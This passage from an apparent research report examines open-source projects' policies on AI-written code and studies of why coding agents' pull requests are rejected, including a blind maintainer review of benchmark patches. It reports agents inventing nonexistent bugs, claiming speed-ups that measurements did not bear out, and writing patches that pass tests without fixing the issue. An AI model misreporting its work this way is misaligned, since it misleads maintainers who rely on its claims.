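The QEMU argument also exposes a weakness in the test. When agents' patches are useless, a project loses nothing by banning them, so even a small legal risk justifies a ban. As the patches get better, the same ban turns away useful work. A project could then drop a copyright rule because agents improved, even though the rule was never a judgment on agents. A relaxed ban therefore doesn't prove that the original reason for it was quality.

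Other projects have loosened their rules or considered tightening them. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that in November Libreboot, which makes free startup firmware for computers, replaced its total ban with a policy of reducing AI-generated contributions, with exceptions allowed. Around the same time, nyalldawson proposed in *Add QEP428* (2026) that QGIS, a mapping program, change its policy to a strict "NOT ALLOWED". A proposal for a stricter ban in late 2026 would be surprising if bans simply followed the quality of agents' work.

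### Newcomers and documentation

The Zig programming language project bans AI in prose as well as code. Its main argument is about what reviewers get for their time. An experienced developer often spends longer reviewing a newcomer's first patch than they would have spent writing the change, which is worthwhile if the newcomer learns from the review and comes back. In an essay that Robles and German quote, Zig's argument is that AI assistance "breaks" this arrangement completely, because reviewing AI-assisted work does nothing to help the team gain trustworthy contributors.

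Zig would keep its rule even if the AI-written first patch were perfect. The project would get a good patch, but the person who submitted it would have learned little, and the reviewer would know no more about whether to trust them with harder work. Expert agents would reduce the need for new maintainers only if they took over the maintainers' job. That job includes deciding where the language should go, which even a very good contributor doesn't do.

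Zig's maintainers have also complained about machine output. Yang and colleagues quote their description of a GitHub feature that turned a user's simple bug report into a long monologue with "added false information". This is a fair criticism of that tool's judgment. The complaint helped persuade Zig to move to Codeberg, but the argument about newcomers supports the ban without it.

LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, accepts AI-written code if a person understands it, but forbids contributors from using AI on issues labelled "good first issue". The policy describes these issues as generally not urgent and intended as learning opportunities. This rule passes the test more clearly than any other, because easy issues only need to be reserved for people if agents can solve them. Six of the 209 projects in Robles and German's sample, including the Firefox browser, protect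 beginner issues this way.

Rules about documentation are less clear-cut. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requires human-written documentation for its software projects. In the QEMU discussion, Maydell explained a similar preference by saying that code has to compile and pass tests, but only human readers can catch a mistake in documentation. He also wants documentation to record what the developers intended, which is lost if an agent writes it from the code.

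An expert agent would make fewer mistakes, which weakens the first of Maydell's reasons. The second is mostly about information. If a function returns an empty list where its designer wanted an error, an agent that reads only the function will document the empty list as correct, and so would a human expert who had never met the designer. But the expert might suspect a problem and ask, so the rule is partly about judgment. Tsirkin welcomed AI help with documentation because it is so useful to non-native speakers.

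### Projects that refuse outsiders' AI patches but run agents themselves

Some projects refuse contributions from outsiders' agents while the maintainers' own agents write much of the code. The maintainers would not use the models if they thought they were hopeless. These cases therefore help separate three possible sources of bad work: the model, the context it has about the project, and the operator, the person who sets the task and decides what to do with the result.

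tldraw makes a drawing canvas that other developers build into their apps. Its chief executive, Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, explained in January why the project would automatically close outside pull requests. Ruiz writes code with AI and expects the team to do the same. The outside patches had looked good, passed the tests, and in some cases gone in. Then Ruiz noticed that authors ignored the project's template, abandoned even large changes because they hadn't signed a required agreement, and had dozens of similar PRs open elsewhere. Some patches ignored existing patterns in the code. Ruiz repaired one or two by asking Claude to use a particular helper function or an existing interface component, all the while thinking that it would have been easier to start from scratch.

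Later patches were better formed but claimed to fix bugs that didn't exist. Ruiz traced the problem to his own script, which had Claude expand his rough notes about bugs into full issues with an analysis of the cause. If a note was too vague, Claude sometimes made up a bug or proposed a junk solution. Ruiz could recognise these issues and close them, but outsiders couldn't, so they gave the issues to their own agents, which wrote patches for the nonexistent bugs. Nobody had tried to write a serious patch from the short notes he used to file, such as "fix bug in sidebar".

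According to Ruiz, the missing step was to "read the issue and decide whether it made sense", which he would have done and the contributor could not. This suggests that the contributor lacked context, since only Ruiz knew what the note had meant. It also suggests that the operators were at fault, because they submitted patches without finding out whether the problem was real.

The models are still partly at fault. An expert colleague who received a vague note would have asked what it meant, but Claude invented the missing details, even though it was working for someone who knew the project well. Whether the outsiders' agents could have noticed a problem depended on the issue. An agent can discover that a bug doesn't exist by trying to reproduce it, so chasing an imaginary bug is a failure to check. Building a feature that Ruiz has since decided against is mostly bad luck, because nothing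 in the code would reveal the decision and a careful human newcomer would also have trusted a detailed issue from the project's own chief executive.

tldraw's rule would probably survive better agents. Ruiz asks why he would want somebody else to write the code if writing it is the easy part, and concludes that outside code is probably worth less than nothing when bad work looks like good work. Better agents would make the bad work rarer, but they would also make it even easier for tldraw to produce the patch itself. He still wants outsiders to report problems and join discussions.

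Flue, a framework for building agents, has a similar rule. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue closes every outside PR and converts it into an issue if it fixes a bug, or a discussion if it proposes a feature. Flue's contributor guide mentions "Drive-by AI slop PRs", a complaint about quality, but the rule applies to all outside patches, including a human expert's. Meilisearch, a search engine, excludes generative AI content only from "external contributions" (policy quoted in Open Source Says No, a catalogue of current bans), which leaves the company's staff free to use it.

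Vercel, a cloud hosting company, still accepts outside pull requests to its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026 the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes how the team responded with a set of agents that each do one job, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it or reviewing the fix. After about four weeks these agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests merged each week, though a person on the team still merges every change.

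Vercel deals with tldraw's problem by setting up its agents to check whether a request makes sense before they build it. In July, for example, a user asked for a way to block certain websites from an AI's search results. One agent wrote a small test program to confirm that the toolkit lacked the feature, then wrote a specification and checked that the feature fitted the toolkit's design. A second agent built it and ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked, and a third reviewed the change. Grammel read the evidence and the code before merging.

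When an agent produces the wrong thing, the remedy is a better prompt, better context or a new automated test, which suggests that many failures come from how people set agents up. In a video that MacManus quotes, Grammel says the team develops "trust in that particular agent configuration", which is different from trusting a model in general. But Vercel sells the infrastructure that the system runs on, and Grammel and Dodds don't say how often runs fail. A project that needs a separate agent to check each request has also found that it can't rely on one agent to think of checking.

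These cases are weak evidence against the models' ability to write code, since insiders and outsiders can use the same models. They are better evidence that agents don't reliably seek out missing context on their own. Human newcomers lack context too, but a good one asks before starting and reads old discussions, which an agent can also access.

Some proposed rules show the operator's role even more clearly. *Proposal to strengthen SciPy AI policy* would stop first-time contributors to SciPy, a scientific computing library, from submitting AI-written code, but would let experienced contributors submit code written with the same tools. Of Robles and German's 209 projects, 17 distinguish between new and regular contributors, and five of those exempt trusted maintainers from their AI rules.

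### Is a demand for human understanding a verdict on agents?

All 34 regulating projects in Robles and German's study require contributors to understand what they submit. Robles and German interpret this as a demand on people, because the projects object to contributors who can't explain their code rather than to AI as such. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, gives a similar account of the Rust programming language's main repository, where a polished patch no longer shows that its author understood the problem.

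A good reply is that maintainers would have less reason to insist that a person understand the code if they believed agents understood it as well as experts do. The demand would then reflect a low opinion of agents, even though it is addressed to their users. The *AI usage* rules of Google Benchmark, a library for timing code, explicitly give such an opinion as the reason for the requirement. They state that AI as of June 2026 "does not understand the code" and is merely guessing the next token, and that the person must therefore understand both the problem and the solution.

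Suppose a human expert writes a patch and a friend who can't program submits it. A maintainer could accept this arrangement because the friend can pass questions on to the expert, who can come back next year to fix what broke. If an equally able agent wrote the patch, it could also answer questions if the friend ran it again. But the friend may stop paying for it, and a later session may have no record of why the earlier one made its choices. The project also can't hold the agent responsible. Maintainers could therefore reasonably want a person who understands the patch, even if they thought highly of the agent's work.

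The policy of the game engine Godot (2026) gives both sorts of reason in one sentence. It says that AI "cannot take responsibility", which would remain true of a brilliant agent. It adds that the maintainers can't trust heavy users of AI to understand their code well enough to fix it. That worry would shrink if agents could reliably fix the code themselves, so it implies a judgment about them. In response, however, Godot requires anyone with three or fewer merged PRs to get permission before adding a feature or reorganising much code, whether or not they use AI.

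Vercel's approach offers some support for the reply. Its team deliberately keeps some tasks manual, and each time one comes up, they ask whether the system has improved enough to remove the restriction. So at least part of the human involvement there depends on how good the agents are, even though the team also says that human accountability is central to trust.

When maintainers require a human to understand a contribution, they are partly judging agents, but vaguely. They rarely specify what the agent gets wrong, and a maintainer who only wants somebody to answer questions about the code next year would write the same rule.

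### What each rule is evidence of

| Rule | Stated reason | Evidence about judgment? | Quality concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo: no AI-made content (2024) | Copyright, ethics, quality | Partly, and dated | Checking the work |
| NetBSD: AI code needs written approval | Uncertain origin | No | None |
| QEMU: no AI-generated content (2025) | Contributors can't certify origin | No | None |
| QEMU: AI for limited tasks only (proposed 2026) | Copyright risk, reviewers' time | Very little | None directly |
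| Zig: no AI in code or prose | Review should train contributors | Very little | Accuracy of AI-written reports |
| LLVM: no AI on beginner issues | Newcomers need them to learn | No | None |
| LLVM and others: a person must understand the change | Ownership, useful review | Partly | Checking the work, responding to criticism |
| EFF: human-written documentation | For Maydell, who favours this at QEMU: errors are hard to catch, intentions get lost | Partly | Accuracy, knowing when to ask |
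| tldraw: no outside pull requests | Bad patches, low value of outside code | Partly, mixed with context and operators | Choosing a problem, knowing when to ask |
| Flue: outside patches become issues or discussions | Slop, and a preference for its own process | Very little | Unspecified |
| DuckDB: bug fixes treated differently from features | Features need design judgment | Yes | Choosing what to build, fit with the project |

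Hardly any maintainers allow AI on tasks that need little judgment and restrict it on tasks that need a lot, though one would expect this if they mainly distrusted agents' judgment. Their rules usually distinguish AI work from human work, or newcomers from people they know. Of the 209 projects, Robles and German found only one, the database DuckDB, that explicitly separates bug fixes from new features. Someone can check the result of a bug fix, while a feature requires a decision about what the software should do. Even DuckDB leaves the final decision to its maintainers. QEMU's proposed exceptions follow a similar scale, from mechanical changes up to core code, but Bonzini based it on how easily the project could remove the code after a copyright dispute.

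## Why are agents' pull requests rejected?

Policies rarely specify what agents get wrong, but maintainers sometimes do when they reject a particular pull request. Several groups of researchers have read hundreds of rejected agent PRs to find the reasons. Most used the same dataset, AIDev, and its method of identifying agents' work limits what they could observe.

### How AIDev finds agents' work

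Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced the AIDev dataset in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). To build it, they searched GitHub for traces left by five coding agents. Devin opens PRs from its own bot account. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot agent and Cursor begin the name of the branch (the line of edits that a PR proposes to merge) with a product name, as in "codex/". For Anthropic's Claude Code, they looked for a line crediting Claude as co-author.

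*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version of the dataset with 932,791 PRs opened up to 1 August 2025. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from repositories with more than 100 stars, because it includes each PR's comments, reviews and history. Codex accounts for 21,799 of these and Claude Code for only 459. Agent PRs without the traces used to identify them are missing from the dataset and could end up in a comparison group of human PRs.

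The studies count any PR closed without a merge as "rejected", even if no maintainer turned it down. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open PRs from the account of the person running them, and that person often has the authority to merge. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied agents' performance fixes, which are changes meant to make software faster or lighter. Of the fixes that were merged, the person running the agent had merged 81% for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. When that person closes a PR without merging it, they are often discarding a draft.

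### The reasons researchers could find

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 353 rejected and 364 merged PRs from repositories with at least 500 stars, excluding PRs that only bots had reviewed. Two people coded each PR. A rejection counted as the agent's failure if checks or tests failed, or if a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. It counted as a workflow matter if the PR was a duplicate, stale, only a test, in the wrong place or superseded by another change. Of the 353 rejections, 126 (35.7%) were clearly the agent's failure by these definitions, 110 (31.2%) were workflow matters, and 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason.

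Of the 364 merged PRs, 56 (15.4%) also needed help from reviewers, who either gave feedback that the agent acted on or added commits themselves. They mostly supplied missing tests, CI settings and local conventions rather than repairing the main behaviour. Reviewers helped with 29 of the 49 merged Copilot PRs but only one of the 167 from Codex. Codex may have needed less help, but it is at least as likely that many of its users merged their own work without leaving comments.

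*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found more duplicates and more neglected PRs. It sampled 600 rejected PRs, of which 562 were still online. In 228 cases (38% of the 600), the PR closed without any meaningful human interaction. Another 142 (24%) duplicated other work. Faults in the code accounted for 133 (22%), and 99 of those were failed builds or tests. Only 24 PRs proposed a feature the project didn't want, and in nine the agent repeatedly failed to follow a reviewer's instructions.

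The earliest of these studies, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), searched for PRs labelled "Generated with Claude Code" from February to April 2025 instead of using AIDev. It matched 567 of these PRs with ones that the same people had written without an agent in the same projects. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code PRs and 91.0% of the others. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code PRs, 59 came with no explanation. The most common explanation, in 11 cases, was that the team or the contributor had chosen a different solution. Another five PRs existed only to trigger automated checks.

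Watanabe and colleagues conclude that rejections come mainly from the project's circumstances rather than from flaws in AI code. But 33 PRs is a small sample for that conclusion, and the two raters agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.49).

### Seven reasons found only for agents

To see what was peculiar to agents, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, compared 109 rejected PRs from each of AIDev's five agents with 109 rejected PRs from people. Seven of their categories contained agents' PRs and no human ones:

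- the PR was too large
- it added no value
- it was more complex than the problem needed
- the agent lacked access to necessary information
- the project put the change off
- someone distrusted AI-generated code
- the coders were not sure why it failed

The last item on the list is hardly a reason for rejection, and the whole list covers only 28 of the 545 agent PRs. The distrust category contains one PR, whose project owner promised to "name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge".

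The sample also has five times as many agent PRs as human ones, so a rare reason for rejection can easily appear only among agents. Eight PRs, all from agents, were rejected for excessive size. If people and agents were equally likely to have a PR rejected for its size, all eight would still come from agents about 23% of the time ((5/6)^8 ≈ 0.23). Seven of the eight came from Claude Code, so the pattern may be specific to that product or its users in 2025.

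Some reasons for rejection were more common among human PRs. Poor design accounted for 5.5% of the human rejections and 0.9% of the agents'. A different solution replaced 15.6% of the human PRs and 9.2% of the agents'. Reviewers may put more effort into explaining a design problem to a person, but these figures don't support the idea that bad design was an unusually common reason for rejecting agents' PRs.

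### Why the totals disagree

Researchers sometimes classify the same kind of rejection in opposite ways. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 rejected bug fixes from AIDev. One maintainer had written that the project "went a different way", and Watanabe and colleagues quote a team that was "solving the underlying question in a different way". Neither comment criticises the code, but Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh classify the first as a wrong approach, which they count as an implementation problem, while Watanabe and colleagues treat the second as project context.

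The two studies also treat failed checks differently. Peralta and colleagues accept a failed CI run as evidence of why a PR was rejected, even if nobody commented on it. Nakashima and colleagues looked for reasons in the review discussion and have no category for failed checks. A PR that is closed without comment while its tests are failing is therefore the agent's fault in the first study and unexplained in the second. This probably helps to explain why the share of Codex rejections with no known reason is 35.4% in the first and 82.6% in the second. Counting failed checks gives a reason for more rejections, but the reason can be wrong, since a maintainer may close a PR with failing tests because the project never wanted the feature.

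The studies also classify silence differently. Ehsani and colleagues count PRs without human interaction as abandoned by reviewers, which makes silence sound like a cause of rejection. The other studies label the cause unknown, which seems right. If someone closes their own PR an hour after opening it, no reviewer has neglected it, and a maintainer may read the code carefully without commenting. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers left no comment when they closed most of the PRs they labelled as slop. But 62.4% of the human rejections in the comparison had no explanation either, so silence isn't specific to agents' PRs.

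The reasons for rejection also depend on which agents are in the sample. Devin closes its own PRs after seven days without activity, so inactivity explains 32.1% of its rejections in the comparison by Nakashima and colleagues, but less than 4% for every other agent. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues read, the agent was at fault in 24.2% of Devin's rejections and 47.8% of Codex's. Devin supplied 153 of the 353 PRs in that sample, so agents would have been at fault more often overall if more of the PRs had come from Codex.

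Abujadallah and colleagues, who excluded Codex from their study, found 26 PRs in which the agent's service had failed. In one, a developer gave up because Devin was unreachable and "the session may have died". Such failures are a good reason to close a PR, but they aren't evidence about the agent's judgment.

### Is a duplicate a failure to look?

The totals depend most on whether duplicates and unwanted features count as workflow problems. They arguably do, because the code may be good and the person running the agent may have chosen the task. But they could also count as failures of judgment, because judgment includes picking a problem that nobody has already solved, and an agent could check the open PRs in seconds.

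Agents whose PRs are rejected as duplicates often could not have found the other work when they started. Ehsani and colleagues illustrate their duplicate category with PR #706, which a maintainer closed as "Superseded by PR #715" because the project was consolidating several changes into one. GitHub numbers PRs in the order they are opened, so the agent could not have found #715 by searching before it opened #706.

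Other duplicates may come from people who run several agents at once. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that 79.4% of the PRs in AIDev's popular subset were open at the same time as another agent PR. This makes accidental duplication easy and lets an operator collect several attempts and keep the best. But PRs that are open at the same time can do completely different things, so the figure doesn't show how many duplicates arose this way.

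When maintainers reject a change as unwanted, we should also ask whether the agent failed to check something it could have checked. Watanabe and colleagues describe a large change that reviewers rejected by pointing to the project's policy document, which the agent or its operator could have read first. They also describe a performance change that was technically correct but missed the bottlenecks that mattered, which some measurement might have revealed. In the larger study, by Ehsani and colleagues, the category for unwanted features also includes other complaints. Of the two comments quoted to illustrate it, one calls the PR too old and the other asks for smaller PRs.

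The table below tallies the published categories both ways. "Faults in the change" covers wrong or incomplete code, failed checks, poor design, excessive size or complexity, and instructions that the agent misread or ignored. The last column also includes duplicates, work that a different solution replaced, and changes the project did not want or considered unimportant. Neither column includes inactivity, crashes, experiments or PRs in the wrong place. Percentages in the last two columns exclude rejections with no clear reason.

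| Study | Rejections coded | No clear reason | Faults in the change | With duplicates and unwanted work added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 117 (33%) | 126 of 236 (53%) | Not published separately |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 228 (41%) | 149 of 334 (45%) | 315 of 334 (94%) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 151 (49%) | 43 of 155 (28%) | 72 of 155 (46%) |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 60 (65%) | 7 of 32 (22%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |
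| Nakashima and colleagues, agents | 545 | 384 (70%) | 20 of 161 (12%) | 80 of 161 (50%) |
| Nakashima and colleagues, people | 109 | 68 (62%) | 7 of 41 (17%) | 27 of 41 (66%) |

In the study with the most duplicates, the share of judgment failures rises from 45% to 94% if duplicates are counted as judgment failures. The higher figure is a maximum, because it includes cases like number 706, where there was nothing to find. The lower figure is not a strict minimum, because a failed check can be the fault of the test server. The true share probably lies between the two, but it is hard to be more precise because none of these studies published which of two duplicate PRs came first.

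The bottom two rows are the most informative because the same people coded both groups with the same scheme. Human rejections look slightly worse than agents' on both counts. Part of the difference is due to Devin's automatic closures and to people trying out new tools. After removing inactive PRs and those that nobody meant to merge, faults in the change explain 19% of the remaining rejections for both groups. With duplicates and unwanted work added, the shares are 78% for agents and 75% for people. Only 36 human PRs remain, so this comparison could easily miss a real difference, but nothing here suggests that agents fail for a distinctive set of reasons.

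That comparison covers only the mix of reasons for rejection, so agents' PRs may still be rejected more often than people's. In the same data, about 45% of closed PRs from Devin and Copilot went unmerged, compared with 17% of those from people. Only 14% of Codex's went unmerged, but that rate is hard to interpret because Codex users often merge their own PRs.

### Faults behind silent rejections

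About half or more of the rejections in most of these samples have no stated reason, so it would help to know whether the code was any good. Qi and colleagues tested some rejected performance fixes. Their dataset contains 480 of these, from a later version of AIDev that runs to 24 October 2025, and 61% were rejected without a stated reason. They drew 30 whose descriptions reported a measurement and got 23 of them to run. They then ran the same task on the old and new code, and counted a claim as reproduced if they measured at least half the improvement claimed.

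Six claims held up, four held up partly, and 13 failed completely. In six of those 13 cases, the change made the software slower. A change to the build tool Rsbuild, for example, was described as a speed-up of two to seven times but was slower at every input size. In another project, the agent's "before" and "after" measurements came from the same version of the code. In a third, the patch didn't contain the improvement described, and the program built from it was identical to the old one.

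This was a pilot in which each version ran only three times. An AI agent carried out the runs and invented the test task for 16 of the 23 fixes. The result also doesn't show that maintainers had spotted these faults. Only 3% of the rejection threads contain a request for a measurement, so some maintainers may have rejected bad code by luck.

Merged fixes had problems too. Of 30 that the researchers ran under a stricter procedure, nine brought no significant gain or made things worse, and 14 behaved differently from the old code on inputs that the tests did not cover. The two procedures differ too much for a direct comparison, but merging clearly did not guarantee that a fix worked. One advantage of asking maintainers to review code blind is that researchers can record opinions that would otherwise go unwritten.

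### Which kinds of judgment went wrong?

Among the qualities listed at the start of this report, the evidence that agents fall short is strongest for checking their own work. Ehsani and colleagues attributed 99 of 334 explained rejections to failed builds and tests. They also found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. An agent that can run the tests should notice most such failures before a maintainer does. Some agents may not have been able to catch them, because Abujadallah and colleagues include infrastructure problems among their CI failures.

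The performance fixes are better evidence because many of the measurements the agents reported were wrong or irrelevant. In a graphics project for the game Skyrim, Copilot stored the results of certain lookups so that the program would not repeat them. A reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the PR was closed the same day. Copilot answered honestly, but it could have considered the practical savings before opening the PR.

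Choosing a worthwhile problem comes next, though the evidence is much less certain because it depends on duplicate pull requests. Unwanted features are surprisingly rare in all the studies. Maintainers may reject many of them without giving that reason, or the people running agents may usually pick sensible tasks from the project's own list of issues.

There is little evidence on scope, but it is consistent. Besides the eight oversized PRs in the comparison, Watanabe and colleagues found three among their 92 rejections, including one that the contributor replaced with smaller PRs. Qi and colleagues found that deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged performance fixes and 15% in rejected ones. The difference held among fixes by the same agent and among fixes within the same repository. Rejected fixes more often added new code on top of the old, which leaves maintainers with more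 code to maintain.

A few PRs were rejected because they didn't fit the project. One Claude Code PR bypassed the project's method of saving data, and another built something that existing themes already provided. Review comments add some detail, though they don't necessarily give the reason for a rejection. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compares comments on 483 rejected and 2,035 merged agent PRs. In both groups, comments were most often about features and correct behaviour. Security made up 5.59% of comments on rejected PRs and 3.05% on merged ones, while documentation came up about twice as often in the merged group. Perhaps reviewers only comment on documentation once they expect to accept the code.

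Other qualities hardly appear. None of the coding schemes has a category for a patch that hides a symptom without fixing the cause. To notice this, a reviewer would have to understand the bug better than the author did, and would probably call the fix incorrect. Nine of the 334 rejections happened because the agent didn't follow a reviewer's instructions, but an agent can only fail in this way if somebody gives it instructions. The operator was responsible for many of the clearest cases of PRs that shouldn't have been submitted. One person who opened a PR explained that it was "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this."

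### Evidence from after mid-2025

Almost all the hand-coded rejections date from late 2024 to the summer of 2025, when agents were far weaker than they are today. The failed builds are probably the most dated part of the evidence, because better models and better test setups both reduce them. Duplicate pull requests may have persisted longer, since they depend on other work in the project and on how many agents people run at once.

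Newer data are less informative about the reasons for rejection. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers PRs from January 2025 to May 2026 that change the configuration of servers and cloud services. Its coding scheme fixes several of the problems described above by separating refusals by a maintainer from PRs that the author discarded, and duplicates from changes that something else superseded. Language models applied the scheme to 38,262 PRs that closed without a merge, from people and bots as well as agents. A researcher who checked a sample by hand found that the models had labelled most refusals by maintainers "unclear", so the automatic labels are least reliable for the categories that matter most as evidence about judgment.

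*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) covers PRs up to the end of September 2026 and measures how often reviewers name existing code that the PR did not touch, which is something close to a measure of project knowledge. In one example, a reviewer told an agent that the project more commonly used a different function, already defined elsewhere. Of 92,042 review comments on agent PRs, 6.5% named such code, and the true share is probably higher because the method misses many cases. Farrag found at most a small difference between agent and human PRs in the same repositories, and the difference was not robust. If agents were much worse than people at finding what a project already contains, reviewers should have to name existing code much more often on agent PRs. However, many of the agent PRs came from developers who often work in the project, so some of the knowledge may have been theirs.

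## What do maintainers find wrong when they do not know who wrote the code?

A reviewer who rejects a PR labelled as an agent's work may be reacting to the code or to the label. The label does seem to matter, since practitioners in the survey by Rahman and colleagues were less willing to accept a revision that had passed CI when the question described it as AI-generated. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the results of a blind review by maintainers of three well-known projects, who were not told whether a person or an AI wrote each patch. They rejected AI patches much more often than human ones, although all the patches compared had passed the benchmark's tests.

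### A small trial in August 2025

METR had run a simpler study seven months earlier. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 15 issues from the large JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis, both open source. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent could not see the tests the developers had written for their own solutions, and its code passed all of them in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers read one attempt at each of 15 of the 18 issues and found none that a project could merge without further work.

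Only four of the 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and two had other problems such as long-winded or brittle code. One had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. Three of the four also broke the project's formatting or similar rules, although the agent's instructions were to run any automatic style checks it found. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four patches mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

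One of the four was a function that cuts a piece out of a string by counting visible characters, so that an emoji made of several code points counts as one. It passed all 26 tests, but the agent had written its own character-counting routine when the library already had one, and had added redundant input checks. Neither problem would affect users, but maintainers would have to keep the two counting routines consistent.

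The trial was too small and informal to settle much. The reviewers knew that an AI had written every patch, they did not maintain the projects, and they had no human-written patches to judge by the same standard.

### Four maintainers and 296 AI patches

The later study fixed these weaknesses. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. A model writes a patch for each issue, and an automatic grader runs tests on the patch. METR recruited four active maintainers by email: two from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 issues. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

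The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches mixed with 47 golden patches, the human-written changes that the projects had merged for the same issues. Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the automatic grader, and the 31 that had failed served only as a side check. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable.

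Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issues were open. METR kept the process close to normal practice, with two exceptions. CI would not run on such old versions, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automatic grader. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This favored the AI patches, because inadequate tests had been the most common fault in the August trial, affecting 14 of the 15 patches.

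### Why a 34% acceptance rate counts as 50%

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches, or about 32 of 47, even though the projects had already merged all of them. Some refusals probably reflect a different reviewer's taste or standards that have changed since the merge. The refusals were mostly over small remaining fixes, since the maintainers rated the golden patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average.

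Maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches, which their own projects had already merged, so a model should not need a 100% acceptance rate to count as perfect. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all the golden patches pass the tests.

After the adjustment, the models' test scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers. Without it, the difference was 35 points. These two differences imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23% of all attempts. So they accepted roughly two in five of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with two in three of the golden patches.

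Adjusting the scores by dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers sometimes refuse good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accept some bad ones, the adjusted scores are too high. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, and let *q* be the share of a model's patches that are good. An acceptance rate of 34% then means 0.68*q* + 0.10(1 − *q*) = 0.34, so *q* is about 41% rather than the adjusted score of 50%.

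The golden baseline is also imprecise because it includes only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. At those extremes, the average difference of 24 points would become about 16 or 29, still above zero.

METR also assumed that a maintainer would refuse any patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives an example where this would be wrong. For an issue from pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes, the tests require a function called "get_annotation" that is not named in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. If this happened often, the maintainers would have accepted more patches than METR assumed. In a side check of 27 issues, METR found one where the grader had rejected a valid patch. Correcting for that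 rate hardly changed the results, though METR had not picked those patches at random.

The difference between test results and maintainers' decisions was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, the three projects studied. Pytest and Sphinx had only one reviewer each, so pytest's larger difference could reflect either higher project standards or a strict reviewer.

### Reasons for rejecting code that passes the tests

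METR sorted the refusals by their main reason. Some patches did not solve the problem or contained bugs that the tests had missed. Others solved it but broke something else. The mildest category was code quality, which covers verbose code and code that ignores the project's standards.

The kinds of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without really fixing the issue. They accepted hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4's failures were milder. On many issues where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, the maintainers objected only to the quality of Opus 4's patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5, released at about the same time, was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

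So the newer Claude models' failures were increasingly about how they fixed a problem rather than whether they fixed it. One would expect a new programmer to improve in roughly the same order. The claim that "half of these patches are unmergeable" therefore describes very different situations in 2024 and late 2025, because a patch that needs tidying takes a maintainer much less work than one with a hidden bug.

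METR also converted the results into time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are uncertain because most SWE-bench issues are of similar length. METR found that maintainers' scores rose more slowly over time than test scores, but calls this only weak evidence. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference in how fast the scores rose was small and could easily be chance.

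METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had a single attempt with no feedback, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The golden patches had an advantage because human contributors can usually revise their work in response to reviewers before it is merged. A fairer comparison would judge both kinds of patch at the same stage, either as first drafts or after revision.

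The tasks were also small. The golden patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the August trial, so agents had little chance to make design decisions. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

### Could the maintainers tell anyway?

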